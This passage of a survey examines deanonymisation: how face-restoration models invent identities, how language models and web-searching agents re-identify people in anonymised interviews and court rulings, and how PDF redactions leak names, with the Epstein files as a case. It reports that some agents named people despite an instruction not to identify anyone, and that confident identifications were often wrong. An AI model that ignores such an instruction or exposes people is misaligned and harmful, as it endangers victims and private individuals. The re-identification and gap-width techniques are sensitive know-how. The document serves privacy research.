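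That test compared each restored face with the damaged picture, since many of the pictures had no clear original. It is weakest on badly damaged faces, where drift is most likely, because a recogniser can't compute a reliable embedding from them. The organisers also required a similarity of 0.6 for some collections but only 0.3 for others, to allow for differences in damage. A pass therefore shows only that the restored face is compatible with what the recogniser found in the damaged picture, which may be very little.

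Researchers know much less about how far people trust a restored face. Menon and colleagues asked 40 people to rate the quality of pictures from 1 to 5, and PULSE's faces averaged 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real photographs. But nobody asked the raters whether a face showed the right person. The result suggests that the picture itself would give viewers little warning that the face might be wrong. A test of trust would have to show people a restored face, ask them to pick the person out of a line-up, and record how confident they were when they chose wrongly.

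### Adding other photographs of the person

Reference-guided restoration uses one or more clear photographs of the same person, which may show details missing from the damaged picture, such as the shape of the nose. The references can differ from the damaged picture in pose and lighting, and *TimeWeaver* (2026) also accepts photographs of the person at a different age.

Liu and colleagues compute a description of each reference face, partly with ArcFace, and substitute it for the word "face" in the fixed instruction "a photo of face". A diffusion model generates an image from this instruction while a second network keeps the result close to the layout of the damaged picture. In a test on 150 celebrities, with one to four references each, the restored faces had an average similarity of 0.647 to the true photographs. GFPGAN and another popular program, CodeFormer, both scored 0.546 without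 references.

Niu and colleagues measured what each extra reference adds by running the same model on the same 841 faces, at two levels of damage, with up to three references. The table shows the average similarity to the true photograph.

| References | Moderate damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.627 | 0.143 |
| One | 0.762 | 0.665 |
| Two | 0.793 | 0.703 |
| Three | 0.806 | 0.720 |

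The true photographs had an average similarity of 0.687 to the references, which are real photographs of the same people. Without a reference, the model scored only 0.143, so it was mostly producing somebody else's face. With one reference, it scored almost as high as the true photographs. These scores are more trustworthy than those for HonestFace because Niu and colleagues trained with one recogniser and tested with others.

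References can also help restore small details. Niu and colleagues chose 167 faces with a lasting mark, such as a mole, a scar or a dimple, that was visible both in the true photograph and in at least one reference. Their model kept 160 of the marks, or 95.8%, and the next best model kept 92.2%. People reviewed an AI model's initial judgement of each result. The pictures had only moderate damage or came from another standard test set, so the 95.8% doesn't apply to severely damaged faces.

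### When the reference shows somebody else

These results depend on having a reference photograph of the right person. An investigator trying to identify a blurred face doesn't know who the right person is, and may supply photographs of a suspect.

Liu and colleagues gave their model reference images of the wrong person. The model relied more on the damaged picture when the damage was mild, and increasingly on the reference as the damage got worse. They present this as a good balance between the two sources, which it may be for repairing a family album. They show the effect only in example pictures, without scores, so its size is unclear. *RefSTAR* (2025) describes a similar bias in an earlier method, whose training favoured the reference when the input was poor.

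The scores from *IConFace* suggest the same, although all its references were correct. With severe damage and a single reference, the restored faces averaged a similarity of 0.742 to that reference, while the true photographs averaged only 0.687 across all the references. The restored faces therefore seem to have resembled the reference more than the true photographs did. The damaged picture still influenced the restored face's pose, which was closer to the true photograph than to the references in 95% of cases.

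Suppose the police think that a badly blurred face is Ben's and give the restoration program Ben's passport photograph. The restored face may have the head position of the person in the blurred picture and Ben's features. If a face recogniser then matches it to Ben, the match is largely due to the passport photograph and would look just as good if the blurred face were Ann's.

A simple control would be to restore the same blurred picture several times, using reference photographs of a different person each time. If every result matches its own reference, the picture contains too little information to tell the candidates apart. If only one person's photographs produce a natural face that still fits the picture when blurred again, that would be some evidence that the picture shows that person. Comparing the picture directly with blurred photographs of the candidates would be a cleaner test,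 though.

A phone could also use references that the user didn't choose. *HonestFace* suggests that phone makers could store identity information about celebrities, so that a phone recognises a singer at a concert and automatically improves their face. If the phone mistook a lookalike for the singer, it could add the singer's features to the lookalike's face.

### Searching for a restored face

Some restoration does help face recognition, particularly when a camera has recorded several frames of the same person. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues, 2026) combines embeddings computed from each frame, mainly by averaging them. This partly cancels random errors and keeps features that recur in every frame. A diffusion model then sharpens one frame, guided by the combined embedding. The method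 produces two sharpened versions and averages them, which weakens details that the model invented in only one.

They report that this considerably improves recognition on celebrity photographs and a surveillance collection. The extra information comes from the other frames, much as it did when Positive Security combined frames of pixelated text. An investigator could also search with the combined embedding without generating a face.

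A model that works from one frame has no such help. *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) compared several programs on surveillance faces of about 32 by 32 pixels. VQFR gave finer detail than the others but did not preserve the person's identity or even gender. This was a judgement by eye on a few examples, but a search program would receive the same kind of sharp, detailed face, which may show the wrong person.

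Suppose that a police force searches a gallery of 10 million faces, using a program that wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers. The expected number of false matches is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

If the restored face is accurate and the right person is in the gallery, the list has about 101 names, one of them correct. An invented face gives a list of about 100 names, all wrong, so nobody could tell the two lists apart by their length. The verification accuracies of 78% to 95% in Li and colleagues' test can't be used to estimate the number of wrong names, because they measure how often a recogniser accepts the right person, not how many strangers it would also accept.

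A stricter threshold shortens the list. At a rate of one false match per 10 million comparisons, the police would get one wrong name on average, with a 63% chance of at least one if the matches are independent. The stricter threshold would also reject more correct matches, especially for restored faces that have drifted from the true face.

The calculation assumes that restored faces match strangers as often as ordinary photographs do. They may match strangers more often if the model makes people look more typical than they are. A detective who picks the candidate who lives nearby or has a criminal record may think the search confirmed that choice, but an invented face would also have produced a local candidate by chance.

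## Experiments on guessing removed words with language models

If someone replaces a name with a fixed-size marker, the marker contains no information about the name, so an attacker has only the surrounding text. A language model can use that text to predict the missing word from its sentence, recall the passage or person from its training data, or search the web for someone who fits the remaining details.

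### Predicting a word from its sentence

In *RedactBuster*, Beltrame, Conti and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the type of each redacted item, not the item itself. In "She was born in ___ in 1962", for example, the gap almost certainly hides a place, but thousands of places would fit. The study used 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which trained students had marked everything that needed redacting. Each item belonged to one of eight types, including people, places, dates, organisations and case numbers.

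Beltrame and colleagues converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trained classifiers on those lists. The best classifier chose the right type for 95.8% of test examples, and 98.5% after they adapted the conversion step to the judgments. With equal numbers of each type, a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

These scores are probably too high for real documents. More than a quarter of the examples were artificial, made by blending similar real ones, and Beltrame and colleagues added them before splitting the data into training and test sets. A test example could therefore be a blend of two training examples. They also hid only one item at a time, so a sentence with a hidden name might still show the city and the date. In their sample sentences, the number of asterisks also matches the length of the hidden word.

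Predicting the name itself is much harder. Suppose the only candidates are Ann and Ben. By Bayes' rule,

P(Ann | text) / P(Ben | text) = P(Ann) / P(Ben) × P(text | Ann) / P(text | Ben)

The last fraction compares how likely the remaining text would be if the hidden name were Ann or Ben. If the text fits both names equally well, the fraction is 1, and a guess reflects only which name was more likely before anyone read the document. The sentence reads just as smoothly with the wrong name, so fluency is not evidence that the guess is right.

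Bruce Schneier's short blog post *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024) links to "initial results" from a language model that guessed redacted words using the size of the box over each one, but it reports no recovered words or success rate. One commenter, Maxwell Bland, mentioned "the Elon email", probably one of the emails OpenAI had published during its dispute with Elon Musk. A copy of those emails posted by the GitHub user sdan (2024) has one placeholder for each hidden word, including about 20 in a row after "For example".

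Court documents from Musk's lawsuit later revealed one of the missing names. According to the website Tech Emails, the full sentence was "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The email mentions DeepMind a few lines earlier, so Hassabis was a reasonable guess, but "Google" would have fit just as well. In another email, Musk forwarded a message from a sender whose name is hidden. The message shows detailed knowledge of Tesla's plans, which many people could have had.

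Bland, whose team measured how much the width of gaps in PDFs reveals, added in the same comment that a language model had been useful in that research. The model suggested names, which in a number of cases led the team to the true text and let them check a reading based on the gap. But Bland warned that information in the prompt can bias the guesses towards the answer the user expects.

### Recalling a person from training data

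Researchers can no longer use the OpenAI emails to test how well a new model predicts hidden words, because the model may have been trained on the originals. The same problem affects any test on published text.

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, deliberately measured recall. They replaced each person's name with a placeholder in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies and gave language models the first 1,000 characters of each. GPT-4 named the person in 71% of cases, although the scoring was generous. Each model had five guesses, and matching any part of the name counted as correct, so "Max Orwell" would count for George Orwell. The published scores imply that GPT-4 got the surname right about 62% of the time.

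They also paraphrased the biographies to see whether the models had only memorised the wording. The average score of five good models fell slightly, from 35% to 33%. The models therefore didn't need the exact words, but they could still have remembered facts about the people.

The same approach almost completely failed on anonymised court decisions. Nyffenegger and colleagues tested several models on 7,673 rulings that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court issued in 2019. Only the court knew the names, so it checked the plausible answers. The models identified one person. GPT-4, tested on only 50 of the rulings, replied that the name wasn't in the text. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trained it not to guess, in which case its failure doesn't show that it lacked the information needed to identify people.

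The results improved when the models were given passages from news articles. Nyffenegger and colleagues had identified the person in seven rulings by hand, and collected about 100 related articles on each. They added 1,000 unrelated articles, and a search program picked the five passages most similar to a summary of each ruling. No model identified anybody without these passages, but with them GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, though it gave the full name of only one.

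Five out of seven overstates what an attacker could have done at the time. The researchers had found many of the articles by searching for the person's name, which an attacker wouldn't know. The test shows that GPT-4 could connect a ruling to the right article once somebody had put that article in a small collection.

### Searching the web for the remaining details

An AI agent can now do the searching itself. It reads the anonymised text, then writes search queries and reads the results until it settles on a name. Details that are harmless individually can identify someone when combined. If three independent details each fit one person in 1,000, all three fit about eight people in the world.

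In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a well-known older attack that matches anonymous Netflix film ratings to public information about the same people. When the attacker had the least information, agents identified 79.2% of the people, while a conventional matching program identified 56.0%. In other tests, agents sometimes linked data to a person without being asked to identify anyone.

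In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers had a language model remove names, personal links and account names from online profiles, but keep employers, interests and the names of acquaintances. Agents then searched the web to try to identify the profiles' owners. The same team identified 9 of 33 scientists in a set of anonymised interviews published by the AI company Anthropic.

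Nobody outside Anthropic knows who gave those interviews, so outsiders cannot be certain which identifications are right. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by using 822 artificial interviews based on real people. Wen and Li chose people who had answered questions under their own names on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and had linked to web pages about themselves. GPT-5.4-mini used facts from those pages to write an interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers removed all personal names and details such as the name of a company the speaker had founded. Human judges could not tell the artificial interviews from real ones.

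They tested 15 combinations of model and settings. They allowed those with web access up to ten searches per interview but blocked results from r/IAmA itself. The five best combinations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews and took between 41 seconds and a little over four minutes on average.

Wen and Li turned off web search to measure recall. Three downloadable models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still identified between 15% and 28% of the people. The interviews were new, so the models could not have memorised them and must have recognised the people from the facts.

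The order of events in each search also helps separate recall from discovery. If an agent searches for the right name before that name has appeared in any result, it has probably recalled or inferred the name and is checking it. Kimi K3 did this in 22.4% of all interviews, and found the name through its searches in another 19.1%. When Wen and Li repeated both groups without web access, Kimi K3 still got 81% of the first group right and 25% of the second. The best Gemini and GPT configurations found three to five times as many names by searching as by recall.

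Even the best configuration got the right person to appear in the results in only 53.3% of interviews, but once the name appeared, the agents chose it 91.2% of the time. Finding the name was therefore the main difficulty, which explains why people in some professions were much easier to identify. Counting only confident answers, the configurations identified an average of 51% of professors but 6% of actors. A university page may list a professor's exact research area, whereas a large cast shares a film's credits.

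The scoring program accepted similar names to allow for spelling mistakes. Its formula would count "John Stone" as a match for "John Smith". This can only raise the totals, though probably not by much, since few wrong answers will be so close.

The 48% figure also doesn't apply to people in general, because everyone in the test had published facts about themselves online and the interviews were built from those facts. When Wen and Li ran agents on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. That figure may be too high or too low, because the checks mainly required the agent to give the same name in at least three of four runs, and an agent can make the same mistake every time.

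### Success after protection, and what the text loses

Wen and Li then tried several ways of protecting 143 of the artificial interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one configuration had solved, so the success rates before protection are higher than in the full test. The table shows the percentage of people identified, both on average across 12 configurations and by Kimi K3.

| Treatment | Average | Kimi K3 | Characters changed (%) |
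|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 97.2 | 0 |
| Names, places and similar items masked | 62.0 | 85.3 | 0.42 |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9 | 65.0 | 1.50 |
| Passages that earlier attacks had used removed | 35.1 | 54.5 | 2.64 |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2 | 56.6 | 0.85 |

Masking, the standard method for releasing text data, gave little protection here. It removes items in fixed categories, such as cities and companies, but leaves descriptions like "I spent six years restoring church organs before I went into software". Replacing details with false ones worked better, but some agents noticed that the details contradicted each other, assumed that the transcript contained errors, and kept the right name.

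The share of characters changed is a poor measure of what the text loses, since changing one word can make an interview false. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured usefulness more directly. They listed facts about each interviewee and points the person had made, paired the facts with the points, and had an AI judge check how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover. They used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, and an earlier attack had apparently identified the interviewee in all of them. The table shows how many of the 53 interviewees each agent still identified.

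| Protection | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with Microsoft's Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6 |
| One short request to a language model to anonymise the text | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0 |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3 |
| AURA, the researchers' own rewriting method | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1 |
| Random word replacement at its strongest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

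Only random replacement stopped all three agents, and it left nothing the judge could recover. AURA kept about three quarters of the information, but GPT-5.4-mini still identified seven people. A longer request to a language model, which also listed what to preserve, did worse than the short one, letting GPT-5.4-mini identify 33 people.

These counts combine what the agents remembered with what they found, so they don't show how much of the remaining risk comes from recall. Experts judged which answers were right, but the interviewees never confirmed those judgements. The comparison between methods is still informative because each method was tested on the same interviews against the same agents.

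### Inference about everyone in a document

A document can expose people other than its main subject. A court judgment, for example, may describe the applicant's children, a doctor and several witnesses as well as the applicant. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a language model could still infer about each person in a document after anonymisation.

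They used 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with about four people in each, and listed what a reader of the original could learn about each person in 15 categories, such as age, occupation and nationality. They anonymised the judgments in various ways, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find every person and infer the same details. If Oᵢ is the number of details about person i in the original and Aᵢ is the number that the model still inferred, the share protected is

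1 − Σ Aᵢ / Σ Oᵢ

A partly correct answer, such as "California" for Los Angeles, counts as half. Oh and colleagues also averaged the protected share of details across people, because a total can hide one person's exposure. Suppose a judgment contains eight details about the applicant and two about a witness, and the model infers two about each. Overall, 60% of the details are protected, but the share is 75% for the applicant and zero for the witness, an average of 37.5% per person.

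A program trained to mask names and similar items covered 99.7% of the direct identifiers in the judgments but protected only 33% of the details. When GPT-4.1 removed the identifying items instead, the share of details protected rose to 67%, but a combined score for readability, meaning and similarity to the original fell from 0.87 to 0.75. A method designed to protect the applicant left other people more exposed. One version protected 47% of the applicant's details but only 36% of all people's details.

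Inferring a detail such as someone's sex or nationality doesn't identify them, since these details are often obvious from a judgment and fit millions of people. Claude may also have recalled some details, because the court publishes these judgments and they may have been in its training data. Oh and colleagues ran the same test on 151 short online texts about invented people, so no model could have learned about them from news or biographies. The masking program protected about 60% of the details, which means the model could infer the other 40% without knowing the people. These texts were far shorter than the judgments, so the difference between 33% and 60% doesn't measure the effect of recall.

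None of these experiments used medical notes. Oh and colleagues point out that their method would first need adapting to the categories of identifying information in US health privacy law. A web search might also be less useful for identifying a patient than a professor, because few people publish their diagnoses. But a relative or an employer may already know the date of an operation and could recognise the patient without one.

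### How often a confident answer is right

Someone who receives a name from an agent needs to know how far to trust it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that of all the guesses it makes with 60% confidence, 60% are right:

P(right | stated confidence = p) = p

Wen and Li asked the models to state their confidence in words, such as "High" or "Very High", so this exact test isn't possible, but the ratings were still informative. With web access, 18% to 45% of all the names suggested by the six strongest configurations were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked "High" or "Very High". An attacker with thousands of transcripts could therefore ignore the less confident guesses and keep a list that is mostly right.

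But the accuracy of guesses with the same confidence rating varied between models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the "Very High" guesses were correct, but only 44% of the "High" ones were. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash lost its web access, the accuracy of its "Very High" guesses fell from 99% to 55%. Confidence was also less reliable for some professions. About 10% of the confident guesses for professors were wrong, compared with 52% for actors.

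Accuracy also depends on how many of the people have left enough traces online to be identified. Suppose an agent confidently names the right person in 35% of interviews with such people and a wrong person in 2% of all interviews. If everyone has left enough traces, about 95% of its confident answers are right. If only one person in 20 has, 100 interviews produce on average 1.75 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so a confident answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

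When Wen and Li ran checks on Anthropic's dataset of real interviews, an agent named a particular person for 72 transcripts, most with high confidence. The name held up for only 42 of them when they ran the agent again. The people named for the other 30 might have faced questions about interviews they never gave.

Weaker models name the wrong person far more often. When Wen and Li instructed the agents not to identify anyone, the average success rate on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, mostly because the stronger models stopped giving names. However, in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already returned it. GPT-4.1 Mini, which had no web access, largely ignored the instruction, naming somebody in 122 of the interviews and getting nine right.

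## Audits of redacted documents that were published

Unlike researchers running an experiment, courts and government departments redact documents under deadlines and with whatever software they have. Redaction in their published documents fails in three main ways. The hidden text may still be in the file, the layout may reveal deleted text, or a reviewer may have missed a name.

### Text left under the box

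Bland and colleagues tested redaction software, then searched published documents for similar faults. They chose tools much as an ordinary user would, searching Google for phrases such as "PDF redaction tool" and trying every tool in the first five pages of results. The table groups the 11 tools by what they left in the file at their usual settings.

| Left in the file | Tools |
|---|---|
| The full text | PDFzorro, PDFescape Online |
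| The width of the gap and tiny shifts in letter positions | PDFelement, Qoppa PDF Studio, Foxit PDF Pro, Nitro PDF |
| The width of the gap | OpenText Brava, iText pdfSweep |
| The approximate width, in a picture of the page | Adobe Acrobat, Rapid Redact, redactpdf.com |

PDFzorro and PDFescape only drew a black box over the text. Their developers have since fixed this. The researchers also told Adobe and Microsoft about the leaks from letter positions. Both accepted that the attack was possible, but as far as the researchers knew when the paper appeared in 2023, neither had made changes that would do much to prevent it.

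Bland and colleagues wrote a program that finds live text under boxes by looking for filled rectangles drawn over letters. They ran it on about 10 million documents in RECAP, a public archive of US federal court filings, and found 6,541 readable names in 710 documents. Some boxes covered whole paragraphs, and the hidden text totaled about 140,000 words. The researchers sent a list to the US courts, which notified the people affected. In three collections of other government documents, the researchers found no such text.

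The US Justice Department seems to have repeated the courts' mistake in December 2025. The Epstein Files Transparency Act required it to publish its files on Jeffrey Epstein by 19 December, and within days readers were copying text from under black boxes. This takes no AI, because an ordinary PDF viewer is enough, as Daring Fireball's *Trump Justice Department Dopes Made the Rookiest of Rookie Mistakes* (2025) points out.

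But the copied text seems to have come from older documents. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined the new release for the PDF Association, an industry body. Every page published under the Act has a number beginning with "EFTA", but the pages in the news reports that Wyatt checked had no such number. They came from court exhibits that the department had released earlier, including one from a case against the bank JPMorgan Chase. In the new files that Wyatt sampled, the pages were images and the department had blackened the pixels themselves, which left nothing underneath to copy.

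Wyatt concluded that the department had redacted the first seven sets of files correctly, but a small random sample can't establish that. If 1% of the 4,085 PDFs in those sets were incorrectly redacted, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 60% of the time. Wyatt looked only briefly at the eighth set, which had 10,593 more PDFs, and wrote before the much larger release of January 2026.

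Wyatt found some hidden data in the sampled files, including a record of the software that had processed them. The data exposed nobody, but PDF viewers don't display it, so a reviewer who only looked at the pages would have missed it.

### How letter positions survive deletion

Deleting the redacted characters can still leave clues to them in the layout. A PDF usually stores a line as a string of letters with occasional numbers between them. The viewer places each letter where the previous one ended, using widths from the font file, and a number in the string moves the next letter slightly. In an example from Bland and colleagues, the words "Exhibit A." have the number −2 between the "h" and the "i". The unit is a thousandth of the type size, so in 12-point type the shift is less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

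When a tool deletes a name, it usually puts one large number in its place, which gives the width of the gap.

Microsoft Word's corrections are a second clue. Word adds up, from left to right, the small differences between its internal letter widths and those in the font file. Once the total passes three units in either direction, Word writes a correction into the line and resets the total to zero.

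Suppose that Word makes a correction when a running total passes three, and that each letter after a name adds 1 to the total. Two names are equally wide, but one leaves the total at 2 and the other leaves it at 0, so the correction comes at the second letter after the first name or the fourth letter after the other. If someone deletes the name from the PDF, the correction stays where it was and shows which of the two names had been there. Bland and colleagues spent months working out Word's exact rules, which changed with the 2019 version and also depend on how the author edited the line.

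The attack doesn't work on most numbers. In nearly all fonts the digits 0 to 9 are equally wide, so the width of the gap reveals how many digits are missing but not which ones.

### Testing names against the gap

Edact-Ray, a program by Bland and colleagues, tries names in a redacted gap and discards any that would not reproduce the exact width and letter shifts in the file. It tests 80,000 names a second on an ordinary laptop, so it can check a list of 151,671 American surnames in about two seconds.

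How much this narrows the field depends on how many names share a width. If 10,000 surnames fall into 500 distinguishable widths, the average width fits

10,000 / 500 = 20 surnames

An attacker who knows nothing else has 20 candidates. But if the document is about an office with 40 employees, all with different surnames, each of the 39 wrong ones has a 1 in 500 chance of fitting the gap. The chance that none of them fits, which leaves only the right name, is

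(499/500)³⁹ ≈ 92%

The same calculation shows how the method can lead an attacker to the wrong person. If the redacted name belongs to a visitor, there is still about an 8% chance that at least one of the 40 employees' names fits. That false match would look as exact as a correct one.

Real names aren't spread evenly over the widths. If half of the 10,000 surnames had one of just 50 widths, each of them would fit the same gap as 99 others. The other half, spread over the remaining 450 widths, would average about 11 names per width. The average over all 500 widths would still be 20.

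Bland and colleagues tested a list of 235,560 names on lines from court documents in 12-point Times New Roman. The names had 2,017 different widths on average, or about 117 names per width. Rounding the widths to the pixels of a 300-dot-per-inch scan left only 252 widths, with about 935 names each.

They also simulated the full attack on text from the *New York Times*. They put surnames into 10-point text, deleted them, and had the program choose the most common surname that fitted. The table shows how much information the layout revealed, out of the 13.1 bits needed on average to specify a surname, and how often the program chose correctly.

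| Font and program | Bits revealed | Correct guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no letter shifts | 7.8 | 28 |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59 |
| Calibri, no letter shifts | 11.4 | 66 |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81 |

Calibri reveals more because its letters have more varied widths. (The paper's conclusion gives 14% for surnames in Calibri, which conflicts with its results.) Full names were harder to guess. For the same versions of Word, 20% of guesses were correct in Times New Roman and 38% in Calibri.

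These rates depend heavily on common surnames, because the program always chooses the most frequent name that fits. When the researchers treated every surname as equally likely, the 81% rate fell to 33%. The simulation also guaranteed that the list included the missing name and that the program had correct information about how the PDF was made, but an attacker cannot be sure of either.

### What the attack recovered from real documents

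Bland and colleagues then searched four collections for properly deleted names. So that they could trust their model, they attacked only gaps of one or two words that clearly hid a name (or, in the historical archive, a nationality). Each gap also had to come first on its line, on a page whose letter shifts matched Word's rules exactly.

| Collection | Pages | Redactions | Met all the conditions |
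|---|---|---|---|
| Documents released under the US Freedom of Information Act | 490,000 | 45,000 | 711 |
| Reports by US inspectors general | 520,000 | 13,000 | 58 |
| Digital National Security Archive, a historical collection | 12,000 | 235 | 9 |
| Court documents found by searching for "redacted" | 340,000 | 1,221 | 0 |

A total of 778 redactions (1.3%) were vulnerable. Many others probably leak, since the researchers left out most ways of producing a PDF and consider any deletion of one or two words insecure.

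The program recovered far fewer than 778 names. For more than half of these redactions, no name on the list fitted. The paper's conclusion mentions "deredaction" of 348 redactions in the first two collections, meaning that the program returned at least one candidate for each. In the Freedom of Information documents, it returned a single name in three cases and a median of 494 candidates. In the inspectors general's reports, it never returned just one, and the median was 1,081. It did better on the historical archive, where the missing words were nationalities from a list of only 509, and five of the nine redactions had a single match.

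A list of candidates may also leave out the right name. Bland and colleagues estimated, from the forms that names took in other court documents, that this happened in about 17% of cases. They therefore describe the method as a way to rule names out. The list contained the right name in the few cases they could check. For two of these checks, they took names that were still readable under a box and deleted them before running the attack. The program returned 24 candidates for one name and 210 for the other. The right name was not the most common on either list, so guessing by frequency, which did well in the simulation, would have picked the wrong person both times.

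The attack uses Word's rules, some arithmetic and a list of candidates chosen by a person, but no AI. A language model can suggest names for the list, as Bland later reported, or rank the 494 candidates by how well they suit the rest of the document. Bland and colleagues expected models such as GPT-4 to help most with longer gaps. In a sample of 100 redactions, 26 were phrases too long for their method, because too many combinations of words would fit. A model that proposed only plausible phrases would shorten the list of combinations, but it could leave out the true one.

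The layout of the Epstein files pages that Wyatt examined reveals less, because the pages are images with about 96 pixels per inch. In 12-point type, one pixel is more than 60 times the unit in which Word corrects letter positions. Most of the letter shifts are therefore lost, although grey pixels at the edges of letters can preserve some finer detail. The gaps still show roughly how wide the missing words were.

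Some of the documents are in Courier, a font in which every character has the same width. As Wyatt notes, anyone can count the missing characters by comparing the gap with the lines above and below. In Bland and colleagues' simulation, knowing the number of letters in a surname provided only 2.9 bits of information, enough to cut a list of candidates to about a seventh of its length. That would still leave about 20,000 names from a list of 150,000, but might leave only one or two from a list of ten suspects.

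### Names that reviewers missed

The most serious privacy failure in the Epstein files required no technical skill to exploit, because reviewers had failed to redact details that identified victims. In early February 2026, days after publishing more than three million pages, the Justice Department took down several thousand documents and media files that might identify victims. It blamed technical or human error. Removing the files did not affect copies people had already saved, and Bland and colleagues warn that a badly redacted PDF remains a risk as long as copies exist.

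The department's own instructions help explain how reviewers could miss a name. U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), dated 4 January, describes a confidential list of victims' names that the review software highlighted in each document. The highlighting could miss a misspelt name, and it did not work at all on images or Excel files. The protocol warned reviewers about both problems and told them to read each document carefully. It also told them to cover the faces of all women in pictures except Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell and well-known public figures. (People later asked chatbots to "unblur" photographs from the files.)

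The number of pages made careful reading difficult. In December, according to a department letter quoted in emptywheel's *The Most Complex Friday Night News Dump, Ever?*, 187 lawyers did the first review and 25 others checked that victims' details were hidden. By the end of January, the first-level team had grown to more than 500, and the department had collected more than 6 million pages, or about 12,000 per reviewer. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress in a letter of 30 January that 40 specialised lawyers then checked a sample of the work. Prosecutors in New York and Florida also checked some of the material for victims' names.

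Checking a sample of pages can reveal a mistake that many reviewers are making, but it will miss most isolated mistakes. If reviewers had overlooked an identifying detail on one page in 1,000, about 3,500 of the nearly 3.5 million published pages would have contained one.

Duplicates made this worse. The same email might appear in the files of several offices, and the letter accepted that reviewers had probably redacted copies differently. Suppose that reviewers hide a name correctly 99% of the time, and that ten copies of an email go to different people. The chance that at least one copy shows the name is

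1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A single readable copy of a file can reveal what was redacted in nine others, as Associated Press reporters found when they compared versions of the same file. The list of victims also changed during the review. The department added names after talking to victims' lawyers and removed others, so two copies could differ even if both reviewers had followed their instructions. The pages were already public by the time the letter gave victims an email address for reporting such errors.

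Online publication also makes it easy to find a name that redactors missed. The Act requires a "searchable and downloadable" database, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). Anyone who already suspects that a person was a victim can therefore search for that person's name, which might have gone unnoticed for years among millions of pages on paper.

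The same review also appears to have redacted material it should have left visible. In June 2026 a judge ordered the department to release unredacted versions of several files or explain why it could not, according to CBS News' *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why*. One of the redactions covered an email address of Epstein's. Under the January protocol, reviewers were supposed to leave such addresses visible, so this redaction looks like a mistake, unless it was already in the document when the department obtained it or dates from the December review.

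### Whether AI did the redacting

The order came in a lawsuit that Katie Phang, a journalist and lawyer, filed in April 2026. She alleged that the department had missed its deadline, withheld records and redacted documents improperly, according to The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026). The complaint also covers incomplete redactions that harmed victims, according to *Journalist Sues DOJ Over Epstein Files*.

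In November 2026 the department filed a declaration naming Everlaw, a legal document platform with some generative AI tools, as its review software. Phang (2026) overstated the evidence by writing on Substack that the department had admitted using "AI software to redact & withhold documents". Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether reviewers had used the AI tools for the documents Phang discussed. The filings also included instructions for applying redactions in batches, which a program can do without AI. Batch redaction can treat duplicates consistently, but it can also repeat one wrong decision across many files.

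The declaration may be weak evidence. Raw Story called it sworn, but a lawyer quoted in *DOJ's 'strangest' Epstein response blows hole in Todd Blanche's defense* (Kelty, 2026) pointed out that the official had not made it under penalty of perjury. The attached list of records behind the department's decisions had only 21 items, about half of them already public, and the lawyer argued that it left out internal messages about what to redact. The judge had ordered the full record by 1 December.

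According to Phang, the department admitted in another November filing that it had first redacted certain notes of FBI interviews in October (Raw Story, *Blanche's 'telling' slip-up in filing leaves door open for Epstein files release*, 2026). October was ten months after the legal deadline.

The January documents describe a mainly manual process in which software highlighted names and lawyers decided what to black out. On that evidence, AI is not needed to explain either the missed names or the hidden email address.

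AI matters more for identifying people from the details that remain. The U.S. Department of Justice told reviewers to remove facts such as when and where a victim had gone to school or held a job, because these could identify someone even without a name. The web-searching agents in Wen and Li's tests identified people from similar clues. A reviewer who hides every name on the list but overlooks a school and a graduation year may leave enough for an agent to identify someone, and searching the document for names would not reveal the mistake.

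## Reported cases of AI-generated unmasked faces and the harm they did

Anyone with an account on X can publicly ask Grok to remove a mask or a black box from a photograph. In three major news stories between September 2025 and February 2026, people used Grok or similar tools on pictures of someone whose face was hidden or unclear, and the generated faces reached large audiences.

### The officer in Minneapolis

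On 7 January 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers approached the car of Renee Good, a 37-year-old American, in Minneapolis. Good started to drive away, and one officer shot and killed her at close range. Videos of the shooting spread quickly, but the officer had covered his face.

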